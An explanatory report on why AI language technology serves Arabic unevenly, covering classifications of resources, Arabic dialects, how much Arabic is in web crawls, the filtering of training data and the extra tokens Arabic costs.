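# Unequal AI support across languages, with Arabic as a case

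## What makes a language low-resource, and is Arabic one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that handle language, such as chatbots, translation programs and speech recognisers, work better in some languages than in others. Developers build them from text and recordings, which the world's roughly 7,000 languages have in very unequal amounts. A high-resource language has a lot of digital text, labelled data and software for building AI, and a low-resource language has little. English is the clearest high-resource case, but Arabic is harder to classify. It has more than 400 million speakers, but they speak one kind of Arabic at home and write another, and developers have far more resources for the written kind.

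The written kind is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the shared formal language of books, schooling and news, which almost nobody speaks at home. At home people speak dialectal Arabic, a family of regional varieties such as Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine and Moroccan that have no standard spelling. A school maths problem gives an idea of the distance. Lloyd's hens lay 252 eggs a day on his farm in Toulouse, and he sells the eggs at 5 dollars a dozen. How much does he earn in a week? (735 dollars.) Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, hired professional translators to put this problem and 249 others into MSA and five dialects. Here is the closing question in three of the versions:

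| Variety | The question | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | كم سيكسب في الأسبوع؟ | kam sa-yaksib fi l-usbu'? |
| Egyptian | بيكسب كام من البيض في الأسبوع؟ | bi-yiksab kam min il-bed fi l-usbu'? |
| Moroccan | شحال كيربح من البيض ف كل سيمانا؟ | shhal ka-yrbah men l-bid f kull simana? |

Egyptian puts the question word after the verb. Moroccan has different words for "how much", "earns" and "week", and its word for "week", *simana*, comes from the French *semaine*. Both dialects add a prefix to the verb that MSA lacks, *bi-* in Egyptian and *ka-* in Moroccan. Abo Mokh and colleagues note that textbooks across the Arab world use MSA while teachers often explain in dialect. A pupil asking a chatbot for help could therefore plausibly type any of these versions.

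### How a language model learns, and how researchers test it

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single letter. A separate small program, called a tokeniser, cuts text into tokens. Companies usually charge by the token.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model receives the start of a passage, such as "the hens lay 252 eggs a", and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token ("day") and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make "day" slightly more probable. After a vast number of such steps, the model has picked up spelling, grammar, facts and some arithmetic, because all of these help to predict text. The procedure isn't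 specific to English, but the parameters get few adjustments for words that rarely appear in the training text, and a dialect that people rarely write down has many such words.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train it on sample requests with good answers, and on feedback about which answers people prefer and which requests it should refuse. *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models*, a survey article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, finds that Arabic is short of data at every stage: digitised text for pretraining, annotated examples for teaching the model to follow instructions, and culturally informed data for making its behaviour acceptable. Developers have mostly filled these gaps by translating English datasets, which brings in Western assumptions.

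A model trained on many languages can apply what it learned in one language to another. Without this cross-lingual transfer, models would perform much worse in most languages. Arabic speakers can choose between frontier models, which are the most capable current general models, and Arabic-centric models, which developers build or retrain mainly to serve Arabic. Many Arabic-centric models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

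Researchers compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Abo Mokh and colleagues told each model to end its reply with the answer as a number, then extracted that number and compared it with the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 225 of the 250 translated MSA problems right, an accuracy of 90%. Morocco separates thousands with a full stop where other Arab countries use a comma, and a scoring program that ignored this would mark right answers wrong. The questions can also be faulty. When native speakers reviewed the professional translations, they corrected 4% of the Saudi problems and almost half of the MSA ones, mostly where the translator had misread an English phrase for a mathematical relationship. For speech, the usual measure is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number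 of words spoken.

### What counts as a resource

Raw text is the resource people think of first, because language models are pretrained on it. Arabic has much less text on the web than its number of speakers would suggest. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts poor quality as a separate kind of shortage, where the available text represents a language and its speakers badly.

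Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added information, such as the grammar of each sentence or the correct form of a misspelt word. Making it takes trained people and money. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) looks back on twenty years of this work. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) In the mid-2000s, he writes, Arabic had no public collection of grammatically annotated sentences comparable to the English ones and almost no social media datasets. His projects spent roughly a decade building such resources, mainly for MSA, on the assumption that the results would carry over to the dialects with some adaptation. They carried over poorly, and programs trained on MSA news failed on dialect constructions that MSA lacks, such as the verb prefixes in the egg problem. This is one researcher's experience,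 as he says himself, but it spans two decades and counts against his own earlier work.

Tests are a resource too, because developers cannot fix a weakness that nobody has measured. Abo Mokh and colleagues' benchmark for school maths in Arabic dialects dates from October 2026, and they know of no earlier one.

Software is another resource a language can lack. A basic tool for a language like Arabic is the morphological analyser, a program that lists the possible readings of a written word. *Morphosyntactic Tagging with Pre-trained Language Models for Arabic and its Dialects* (2021) could draw on hand-built analysers for MSA and Egyptian. None existed for Gulf and Levantine, so the researchers had to generate substitutes automatically from small annotated collections. Automatically generated analysers tend to cover fewer words and make more mistakes than hand-built ones.

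Researchers produce a language's other resources, and Arabic now has a large but very young research field. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research*, Arabov (2026) gathered 7,120 papers going back to 1960 and found that about 82% of them appeared after 2020. His total is somewhat generous because it includes a group of 305 papers on Arabic versions of patient questionnaires, which are hardly language technology, but the steep rise after 2020 would probably remain without them.

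There is no agreed rule for combining these factors to decide whether a language is low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that used the term and found definitions based on money and politics, speakers and experts, data and tools, and whether a community has any say in what developers build. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at about 40%. Languages with similar amounts of data can still be in very different situations. Cherokee and Greenlandic are in the same data class, but Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers, and more data would do little for it if it loses them, while Greenlandic has some 50,000 speakers and the support of a government and a school system.

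### Six classes, three tiers and two meanings of "Arabic"

The best-known classification comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted 2,485 languages into six groups by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each had. They measured unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by counting datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium in the United States and the European Language Resources Association.

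| Class | Name | What exists | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost nothing | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Kabyle |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Swahili |
| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
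| 4 | Underdogs | Nearly as much raw text as class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both, and heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Arabic |

The seven winners are English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Mandarin and Arabic. On this scheme Arabic stands above Russian, Italian and Korean.

Microsoft's AI for Good lab put Arabic in the middle of three tiers in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), which sorted languages as groundwork for a study of who uses AI. The high tier contains English, Mandarin, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Italian, Russian and Portuguese. The middle tier also includes Hindi, Polish, Korean, Hebrew and many others, and the bottom tier includes languages such as Chichewa and Guarani. Russian and Italian, which were a class below Arabic in 2020, are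 now a tier above it.

It is unlikely that Arabic got poorer in those five years. The two teams counted different things. What separates class 5 from class 4 is labelled data, so Arabic owed its place at the top to catalogued datasets. Misra and colleagues ignored those. They went by the text in FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages, and by how well current models perform in each language, without stating a numerical cut-off for either. (There is a small circle in this. If poor performance helps to put a language in a lower tier, the tier cannot then explain the poor performance.)

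When languages are classed by counting datasets in catalogues, the result depends on which catalogues are included. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) rebuilt the six classes and added the datasets on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. Eighty-seven languages changed class, 84 of them upwards, and Azerbaijani moved from class 1 to class 4. A language's label also depends on how the classes are grouped into tiers. *Aya Dataset* (2024) merged the six classes into three and called classes 4 and 5 "high", so Arabic is high-resource in that scheme but mid-resource in another three-way scheme.

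The word "Arabic" is the larger source of confusion. Wikipedia's Arabic edition is in MSA, and so was much of the early labelled data, so a count of "Arabic" resources mostly counts MSA resources. Classifications that separate the varieties give quite different results. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's project to translate 200 languages, rated MSA "high" and every spoken Arabic variety on its list "low", from Moroccan to Iraqi. Researchers surveyed for *Building Better* (2024) named MSA as high-resource, alongside English and French, and Egyptian, Algerian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic as mid- to low-resource. Abo Mokh and colleagues call dialectal Arabic low-resource.

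The two habits conflict in *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study that tests models on games in different languages. An appendix puts Moroccan, Tunisian, Iraqi, Levantine, Najdi and Yemeni Arabic in class 5 of the 2020 classification, level with English. It puts Egyptian only in class 3, though Egyptian is the biggest dialect and among the best resourced. This is probably because Egyptian has its own Wikipedia and so was counted separately, while the other dialects inherited the rank of "Arabic". Yemeni Arabic's class 5 label, for example, is therefore no guide to the resources available in that dialect. In practice, Cheng and colleagues still grouped these dialects with languages for which good machine translation is hard to find.

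### The features of Arabic that matter for AI

Diglossia is the use of two forms of one language side by side, one formal and one everyday. People may put questions to an AI system in one form when the information needed to answer them is written in the other. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, includes questions in Algerian, Egyptian, Iraqi and Jordanian Arabic, but the articles containing the answers are all in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal form.

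The usual dialect groups are Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories), Gulf, Maghrebi (Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya) and Sudanese, and many researchers count Iraqi and Yemeni separately. Zaghouani describes the dialects as distinct varieties with their own sounds, vocabulary and word patterns, so it would be a mistake to treat them as casual Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). He thinks their shared name and script confuse as much as they help.

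No authority fixes the spelling of Arabic dialects, so the same word may appear in several forms, and a program will process one common word as several rare ones. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compared the same conversations in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in dialect. The dialect versions had fewer tokens but more distinct words. The paper attributes this to unstandardised spelling, but that can only be part of the reason, since the dialect versions also mix 13 dialects.

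MSA and the dialects build words in the same general way. A root, usually of three consonants, carries a broad meaning, and vowels and extra letters around it form the word. The root k-t-b, which has to do with writing, gives *kitab* (book), *katib* (writer) and *maktaba* (library). Short words such as "and", "will" and "it" then attach to the front or back. وسيكتبونها (*wa-sa-yaktubuna-ha*) is one written word and means "and they will write it". One root can produce a great many written forms, each of them rare, which a tokeniser has to split into pieces.

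Arabic letters stand for consonants and long vowels. Short vowels are written as small marks above and below the letters, and writers usually leave them out, except in scripture and books for young children. The phrase كتب الطالب can therefore mean "the student wrote" if the first word is read as *kataba* ("wrote"), or "the student's books" if it is read as *kutub* ("books"). Readers can tell which is meant from the words that follow. If the next words are "the lesson", the first word is a verb, and if they are "are new", it is a noun. A program that reads the text aloud also has to choose between the two, because they are pronounced differently.

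People also type Arabic in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters, plus digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives the Egyptian example "7aga gameda", roughly "something great", where 7 stands for the consonant ح. Arabizi has no standard spelling either, and it drops the script, the one thing that all the varieties share. Guellil et al. (2019), in *Arabic natural language processing*, found several programs for converting Arabizi into Arabic letters, but none that could tell Algerian Arabizi from Egyptian. Meta's translation project rated even MSA "low" when it was written in Latin letters.

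### Between English and Yoruba

Arabic looks poorly supplied compared with English or Mandarin, but rich compared with most African languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that most of these lack both labelled data and large collections of web text. Yoruba, spoken in Nigeria, Benin and Togo, has over 47 million speakers, according to the review *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (2025), but still lacks basic computing resources. Its writing system has a problem that Arabic readers would recognise, because tone marks and dots under letters determine what a word means.

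The Amazigh (or Berber) languages of North Africa are in an even weaker position, partly because of Arabic. Tamazight is an official language in Morocco and Algeria, but it has declined, which *Awal* (2025), a community project that collects Tamazight data, attributes to colonisation and to Arabization, the policy of spreading Arabic in public life. Its speakers are divided among many varieties, and the standard Moroccan form uses its own script, Tifinagh. *Voice of a Continent* (2025), a survey of African speech data, lists about 690 times as much recorded material for Yoruba as for Standard Moroccan Tamazight.

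Joshi and colleagues reported error rates for a 2019 system that matched English sentences with their translations. It was wrong 7.8% of the time in Arabic, 39% in Kabyle (an Amazigh language of Algeria), 46% in Swahili and 61% in Amharic, a Semitic language like Arabic. Models have improved enormously since then, so only the ranking is still informative, and the Arabic figure is again a poor guide to the dialects. Still, speakers of a low-resource Arabic dialect have an advantage over Yoruba speakers, because a model that fails on their dialect may cope with MSA, provided they can write it comfortably.

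### The answer for each variety

MSA is not low-resource under any of these schemes. Whether it is high- or mid-resource depends on how much weight one gives labelled datasets. Mid-resource seems the better description today, because large language models depend more on raw text than on the catalogued collections that put Arabic in the top class in 2020.

Egyptian has the most resources of any Arabic dialect and falls somewhere between low- and mid-resource. It has over 100 million speakers, a Wikipedia and a hand-built analyser. The *Jais 2* team assembled 1.85 million Egyptian instruction examples in earlier work, although a good part of such material is translated rather than originally written in Egyptian.

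Levantine and Gulf Arabic are low-resource. In 2021 neither had a hand-built analyser, but both had annotated collections. Gulf Arabic may have better prospects, since Saudi Arabia now leads in Arabic language research, ahead of the United States and Egypt, by Arabov's count of author affiliations. However, much of that research is on Modern Standard Arabic.

Maghrebi Arabic is low-resource. In 2019, Guellil et al. found only one publicly available resource for Algerian Arabic. Moroccan Arabic has since gained Atlas-Chat, a small family of open-weight models, but Arabov still lists summarisation in Maghrebi dialects among the field's neglected tasks.

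Iraqi, Sudanese and Yemeni are probably the worst-served Arabic dialects. Summarisation is also a gap for Iraqi and Sudanese. For Sudanese and Yemeni, researchers have done little even on dialect identification (recognising which dialect a text is in). A developer who wanted to collect Yemeni Arabic from the web would need a dialect identification tool first.

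## Why is there so little Arabic text to train on?

Developers take most of their pretraining text from the web, many of them from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large sample of web pages every month and gives the copies away. Only about 0.6% of the pages in its first two releases of 2025 were in Arabic, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes how an Arabic model was built. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) puts English at roughly 40% of the documents in 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024. The two figures come from different years and language detectors, but they imply more than 60 English pages for every Arabic one. English also has more speakers, about 1.5 billion including second-language speakers, but it still has roughly 18 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

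Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, has about 35 million native speakers and less than a tenth as many pages per speaker as Arabic. It made up 0.0046% of pages in the August 2026 crawl, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation of Common Crawl's statistics.

### What the percentages count

Published figures for Arabic's share of the web range from 0.6% to nearly 4% because they count different things. Common Crawl, which reports 0.6%, runs a language detector on each page and counts the page under its main language, regardless of length. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology behind websites, also reports 0.6%, but it counts whole sites, so a one-page shop counts as much as a newspaper with a million articles. The highest figure is an estimate for all web pages from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages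 on the internet.

| What the figure counts | Source | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Common Crawl | *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*; Penedo and colleagues | 0.6% | about 40% |
| Websites | W3Techs; W3Techs | 0.6% | 49.5% |
| All web pages (estimate) | OBDILCI | 3.65% | 20.08% |
| Pages on the million most visited sites | OBDILCI | 1.60% | 21.77% |
| Documents in FineWeb2 | Penedo and colleagues | 1.2% | left out |

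The last row shows one way to get 1.2%, another figure in circulation. FineWeb2, a cleaned collection that Penedo and colleagues made from Common Crawl, has 5 billion documents, 62 million of them in Standard Arabic. The collection excludes English, so 1.2% is Standard Arabic's share of the non-English web.

The Common Crawl figure matters most for training, because the training text comes from the crawl. If OBDILCI's figure is more accurate for the whole web, then the crawl misses a good deal of the Arabic online.

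FineWeb2 also lets us compare how much text each language has left after low-quality text is removed. The speaker numbers below are rounded.

| Language | Speakers | Words in FineWeb2 | Words per speaker | Documents per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 1.2 billion | 543.5 billion | 450 | 530 |
| Standard Arabic | 400 million | 32.8 billion | 80 | 155 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 240 million | 7 | 12 |
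| Egyptian Arabic | 100 million | 345 million | 3 | 9 |

Word counts slightly understate the amount of Arabic text, because Arabic puts into one written word what other languages spread over several, so comparing documents is probably better. On either measure, Egyptian Arabic has less text per speaker than Amharic. The number of speakers doesn't determine how much text a language has. Greek has about 13 million speakers and 22.8 billion words, roughly 70% of the Standard Arabic total, and Persian has more words than Standard Arabic with far fewer speakers.

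### From web page to training text

Some Arabic gets lost before any cleaning begins. Common Crawl has no list of the whole web, so it starts from "seed" domains and follows links outwards, and it may never reach a site that few others link to. To help, researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute donated a list of 30,000 Arabic domains, which ten native speakers had spent about four months rating from a sample of 20 articles each. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) reports that 19,001 domains remained after the organisation removed the poor ones. Only 46% of them appeared in its three latest crawls, and 801 of those no longer contained any Arabic that the software could detect. Some of the missing sites have presumably closed, but the crawler had found them all before, since the original list came from 80 older crawls. Common Crawl is adding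 18,200 of the domains to its seeds and expects the amount of Arabic to grow over time.

Penedo and colleagues then process the crawled pages as follows:

1. A blocklist removes adult sites, and a program extracts the text from what is left, dropping the page's code. A first language check sets the English pages aside.
2. GlotLID, a language identifier with about 1,900 labels, compares the letter sequences on the page with those typical of each language. It returns the likeliest label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A page in Standard Arabic needs a score of at least 0.88, which about 95% of them reach.
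3. Another program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, turns these into a compact fingerprint and groups pages whose fingerprints are similar. One page from each group stays.
4. Quality rules remove pages that look like junk. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words and contain at least two very common words of its language. Other rules limit repeated phrases, odd word lengths and lines without closing punctuation. English limits don't suit every language, so the researchers set several of them from statistics on each language's Wikipedia.
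5. Some of the surviving pages go back in several times, up to ten. Pages that had a moderate number of copies on the web tend to be better than pages with none or with a great many, so they get the most repeats.

Discarding some of the scarce Arabic text produced better models. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on Arabic alone, using the data as it stood after each stage, and averaged their results on a set of Arabic tests (rescaled so that guessing scores zero). The score was 21.7 after language identification, 22.1 after the removal of duplicates, 24.2 after the quality rules and 25.2 after the repeats. *ArabicWeb-Edu* used a large model to grade a million Arabic pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a smaller program to imitate the grades, and used that program to discard the weaker part of an Arabic web collection. Of two models then trained with 7 billion parameters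 each, the one trained on the filtered text did significantly better.

How much Arabic text survives filtering depends mainly on where one starts counting. *AraMUS* (2023), which describes an earlier Arabic model, started with 8.7 terabytes from 90 monthly web crawls and kept 439 gigabytes, discarding 95%. Much of the discarded text was probably the same pages collected again in later months. Filtering for quality alone removes less. When the French company LightOn built an Arabic web collection, a filter for menus, lists and short lines cut it by 38%, from 45 billion tokens to 28 billion. The losses are also smaller for recent pages. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on the successor to the Jais 2 models, applied Arabic-specific rules to 83 crawls and removed 25–44% of documents from 2014–2017 but only about 14% from 2023–2024.

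These choices can greatly change the total. The *Jais 2* team relaxed several of its filters, added poetry, religious texts, textbooks and journal articles, and collected 624 billion Arabic tokens. FineWeb2 has 33 billion words of Standard Arabic, or about 72 billion tokens with the tokeniser that Penedo and colleagues used. This does not necessarily mean that Jais 2 had nearly nine times as much distinct Arabic, since the two teams used different tokenisers and may have treated duplicates quite differently.

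 Either way, it is a small supply: Penedo and colleagues note that recent training runs typically take trillions of tokens.

### Where the dialects go missing

GlotLID has separate labels for Standard, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, so FineWeb2 offers 2.4 million documents labelled Moroccan. When native speakers checked 2,000 of these at random, only 35 (1.75%) were in Moroccan Arabic. An extra filter, which kept a page only if it contained a word typical of Moroccan or had a web address that pointed to Morocco, raised the proportion to 4.14%. If the sample is typical, the collection has about 100,000 genuine Moroccan documents.

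An identifier can do well in laboratory tests and still fail this badly because dialect pages are so rare on the web. As an invented example, suppose that 100 pages in a million are in Moroccan Arabic, and that the identifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly labels 0.5% of the other pages as Moroccan. It would then label about 5,090 pages as Moroccan, of which only 90 (1.8%) would be correct, which is close to what the audit found. Penedo and colleagues add that the text used to train GlotLID represents Moroccan Arabic poorly, a cause specific to that dialect. They did not audit the Egyptian label, so the Egyptian figures in the table above may also be too high.

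The language identifier can also mislabel dialect text as Standard Arabic, and then nobody can find it again. Text can also be dropped because its confidence score is too low for every label. The quality rules can remove more, because people write dialect mostly in short, informal posts, and a 30-word post on its own page fails the 50-word minimum however good it is.

Developers who want dialect text therefore collect it separately, and they don't get much. The Jais 2 team's hand-supervised dialect collection covers 17 varieties and has about 600 million tokens, roughly one in every thousand of its Arabic tokens. (The web part of its data must contain some more dialect, but without a label.)

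### Text that a crawler never reaches

Much of what Arabic speakers say never becomes text, so better software would not recover it. A Moroccan may speak dialect all day at home and at work, then write the day's only report in MSA or French. English speakers also talk more than they write, but they write in more or less the same language they speak.

Dialect writing has grown with phones and social media, but most of it sits in private messages or on platforms that restrict crawlers. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should skip, and says that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its data. This may hurt Arabic more than most languages. By W3Techs' count, Arabic is on 0.6% of all websites but 4.0% of the top 1,000, which suggests that Arabic speakers rely heavily on a few very large sites. However, OBDILCI finds that Arabic's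 share is lower on popular sites, so this is uncertain. Some organisations hold their own dialect text. The AraMUS developers, for example, had a 47-gigabyte in-house collection, more than four times the size of FineWeb2's Egyptian and Moroccan collections combined.

Many Arabic books, newspapers and official records are online only as scans. Scans are images, so their text is missing from FineWeb2, which is built from the code of web pages. The text first has to be extracted with a text recognition program, and Arabic is difficult for these programs. Its letters join up and change shape with their position, and several differ only in their dots. بيت (*bayt*, "house") and بنت (*bint*, "girl") have the same outline, so a speck of dirt or faint printing can cause a program to misread one as the other. Any such errors end up in the training text.

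Educated Arabic speakers also write a lot in other languages. Many universities in the Gulf teach science and medicine in English, many in the Maghreb teach them in French, and researchers everywhere want international readers. A Tunisian doctor may well write an article on diabetes in French or English, which adds nothing to the supply of Arabic text.

Machine translation, by contrast, makes the supply look bigger than it is. A shop or hotel site can produce an Arabic version of every page at almost no cost. None of the FineWeb2 rules checks whether a person wrote the text, so a fluent translation with the right letters, common words and punctuation can pass. An unknown share of those 62 million documents is therefore translated English.

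### Examples for post-training

In any language, a crawler finds few of the sample requests and answers that post-training needs, so somebody has to write, translate or generate them. Alkhowaiter, Alshahrani and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Arabic Post-Training Datasets and Their Limitations*, searched Hugging Face for public Arabic datasets of this kind and sorted 366 of them by task:

| Task | Datasets |
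|---|---|
| Translating between languages | 42.3% |
| Answering questions | 38.3% |
| Summarising | 12.3% |
| Dialogue, reasoning, safety, culture and fairness | fewer than 30 datasets in all |
| Writing code, calling other software, playing a set role, official documentation | none |

Researchers worked on the first two tasks long before chatbots. The empty row includes much of what people now expect from an AI assistant, such as "calling other software" to check a calendar or book a ticket. Safety had only eight datasets, and cultural alignment, meaning data that fits a model to Arab norms and values, made up less than 1% of the total.

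The count dates from 2025 and treats a huge dataset and a tiny one alike. Another 341 datasets had too little documentation for the researchers to assign them a task, and companies keep their best post-training data private. But few models used the public datasets, and most of the datasets had gone more than a year without an update, so even the 81% in the two big categories may be less useful than their share suggests.

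Developers fill many of the gaps with translated or machine-generated examples. Alkhowaiter and colleagues report that the first Jais models learned to follow instructions mainly from translated English datasets, plus two original datasets covering the region and safety. The developers of AceGPT, another Arabic-centric model, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write Arabic examples. They found that its answers reflected the culture better when they prompted it in Arabic than in English.

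Translation has since spread to the earlier stages of training. The main training run of Jais 3 used 30.9 billion tokens of translated reasoning data and 28.4 billion tokens of natural Arabic web text. The translated data includes planning and reasoning about code, which are very rare on the Arabic web. Translation is a sensible way to teach skills that don't depend on the language, but it adds nothing about how Egyptians or Iraqis talk.

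### Would more web text be enough?

Mandarin offers a partial test. Its share of the web is close to that of English or far below it, depending on the count. OBDILCI puts Chinese at 19% of all pages but only 2.8% on the million most visited sites, not far above Arabic's 1.6%. Yet Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models. According to Alkhowaiter and colleagues, Arabic-centric models were still struggling in 2025 to compete with China's DeepSeek and Qwen, even on a public ranking of how well models handle Arabic. ArabicWeb-Edu used a Qwen model to grade its Arabic pages.

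The amount of web text in a language does not by itself determine how well AI companies do. FineWeb2 has more Russian than Mandarin, 589 billion words against 544 billion, and Russia has far fewer people to serve, yet Russian companies are behind Chinese ones. China has a large domestic market and companies that can pay for computing power, engineers and people to write post-training examples. Some of those companies also own the platforms on which Chinese speakers chat and post, so they may be able to use text that crawlers cannot reach.

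Mandarin has more than three times as many web documents per speaker as Standard Arabic, and its speakers write in roughly the language they speak, so its example doesn't show that web text is unimportant. Arab developers with Chinese budgets could pay for post-training examples, scanned books and transcripts of dialect speech, but they would still start with less text than Chinese developers, and with hardly any in the dialects.

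## What happens when a model learns from far more English than Arabic?

English has an advantage over Arabic before pretraining starts. Developers first build the tokeniser, usually from a sample of mostly English text.

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the smallest pieces of text, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, joins the two into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. As an invented example, take a sample with *book* 60 times, *look* 30 times, *food* 20 times, كتاب (*kitab*, "book") 6 times and كتب (*kutub*, "books") 4 times. If the smallest pieces are letters, the first four merges are these:

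| Merge | Most common pair | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + o | 110 | oo |
| 2 | oo + k | 90 | ook |
| 3 | b + ook | 60 | book |
| 4 | l + ook | 30 | look |

If the vocabulary has room for only four new pieces, *book* is now one token and كتاب is still four. The most common Arabic pair, ك followed by ت, occurs 10 times. With ten times as much Arabic in the sample, the pair would have occurred 100 times and become the second merge.

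Real vocabularies have roughly 100,000 to 260,000 pieces, so common Arabic words can get their own tokens. But most tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A University of New Mexico series on AI literacy explains that a basic English letter takes one byte and an Arabic letter takes two. The word كتاب therefore starts as eight pieces, and its first merges only put its letters back together. Many of the written forms that Arabic builds from a single root are also too rare to get their own tokens.

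Splitting a word can sometimes help a model. The description of OpenAI's tokeniser package, *tiktoken 0.14.0*, gives the example of "encoding", which is often split into "encod" and "ing". Because "ing" appears in thousands of other words, a model can learn what it does, but it can learn much less from a single Arabic letter.

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained tokenisers on samples that differed only in their share of French. Each learned 50,000 pieces from 48 million bytes of European Parliament debates. With no French in the sample, a French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English version, but with 25% French, only 1.17 times. Going from 25% to 75% cut the French tokens by a further 2.3% and increased the English ones by 3.8%. So a modest share of a language in the sample achieves most of the reduction in tokens, at least for a language that uses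 the same alphabet as English.

English has no natural advantage in tokenisation. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared token counts across language versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With a Brazilian tokeniser built for Portuguese, the Portuguese version needed 36% fewer tokens than the English. With the tokeniser of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the Chinese version needed 16% fewer tokens than the English.

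### The token ratio

These figures are token ratios. The token ratio for Arabic is the number of tokens in an Arabic text divided by the number in the English version, using the same tokeniser. If the ratio is r and the English version has T tokens, the Arabic version has r × T.

If a text takes T tokens in English and r × T in Arabic, a company that charges a price p per token charges p × T for the English and p × r × T for the Arabic. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so at the same number of tokens per second, an Arabic answer also takes r times as long. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026), which describes a very small Arabic model, reports that adding Arabic pieces to an existing vocabulary cut the tokens per word by 17%, and the time to write a text fell in proportion. Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. A window of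 W tokens holds only as much Arabic as would fill W ÷ r tokens in English. At a ratio of 1.44, a window of 128,000 tokens holds the Arabic equivalent of about 89,000 English tokens, so a long conversation or a textbook reaches the limit sooner.

Two 2023 papers, both summarised in Somide's *The African Language Tax* (2026), made the problem widely known. Petrov et al. found that the same content could need up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia et al. studied 22 languages and showed that speakers of the worst-affected ones paid more for the same service and filled the context window faster. Arabic was never near the extreme, but with the tokeniser of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, Câmara's Arabic text needed 2.72 times as many tokens as the English.

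The gap between Arabic and English token counts narrowed sharply in May 2024, when OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with about twice as many pieces. For its announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the company translated a short greeting into 20 languages and counted the tokens under the old and new tokenisers. The Arabic greeting fell from 53 tokens to 26 and the English one from 27 to 24, so the ratio of Arabic to English tokens dropped from 1.96 to 1.08. OpenAI chose the greeting, which makes it a favourable test, but longer texts also show the improvement. Câmara's Arabic ratio for the declaration fell from 2.72 to 1.19.

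### What Arabic costs now

Serval counted tokens in 1,997 sentences of news that professional translators had put into more than 100 languages. The table gives the ratios for Arabic and two other languages in September 2026:

| Tokeniser | Arabic | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (Tekken) | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.84 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family) | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Google (Gemma 3) | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
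| Alibaba (Qwen3) | 1.66 | 1.56 | 4.56 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and V4) | 1.70 | 1.55 | 2.90 |
| Meta (Llama 3) | 1.73 | 1.58 | 2.63 |

Arabic now takes only slightly more tokens than French, and slightly fewer with the tokeniser of the French company Mistral. Mistral's tokeniser has improved greatly since 2023. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) tested 120 pieces of Python programming help and found a ratio of 3.86 for Arabic with the 2023 version. The Arabic was machine-translated, which makes the exact figure less reliable, but the paper's ratio of 1.44 for GPT-4o is almost the same as Serval's.

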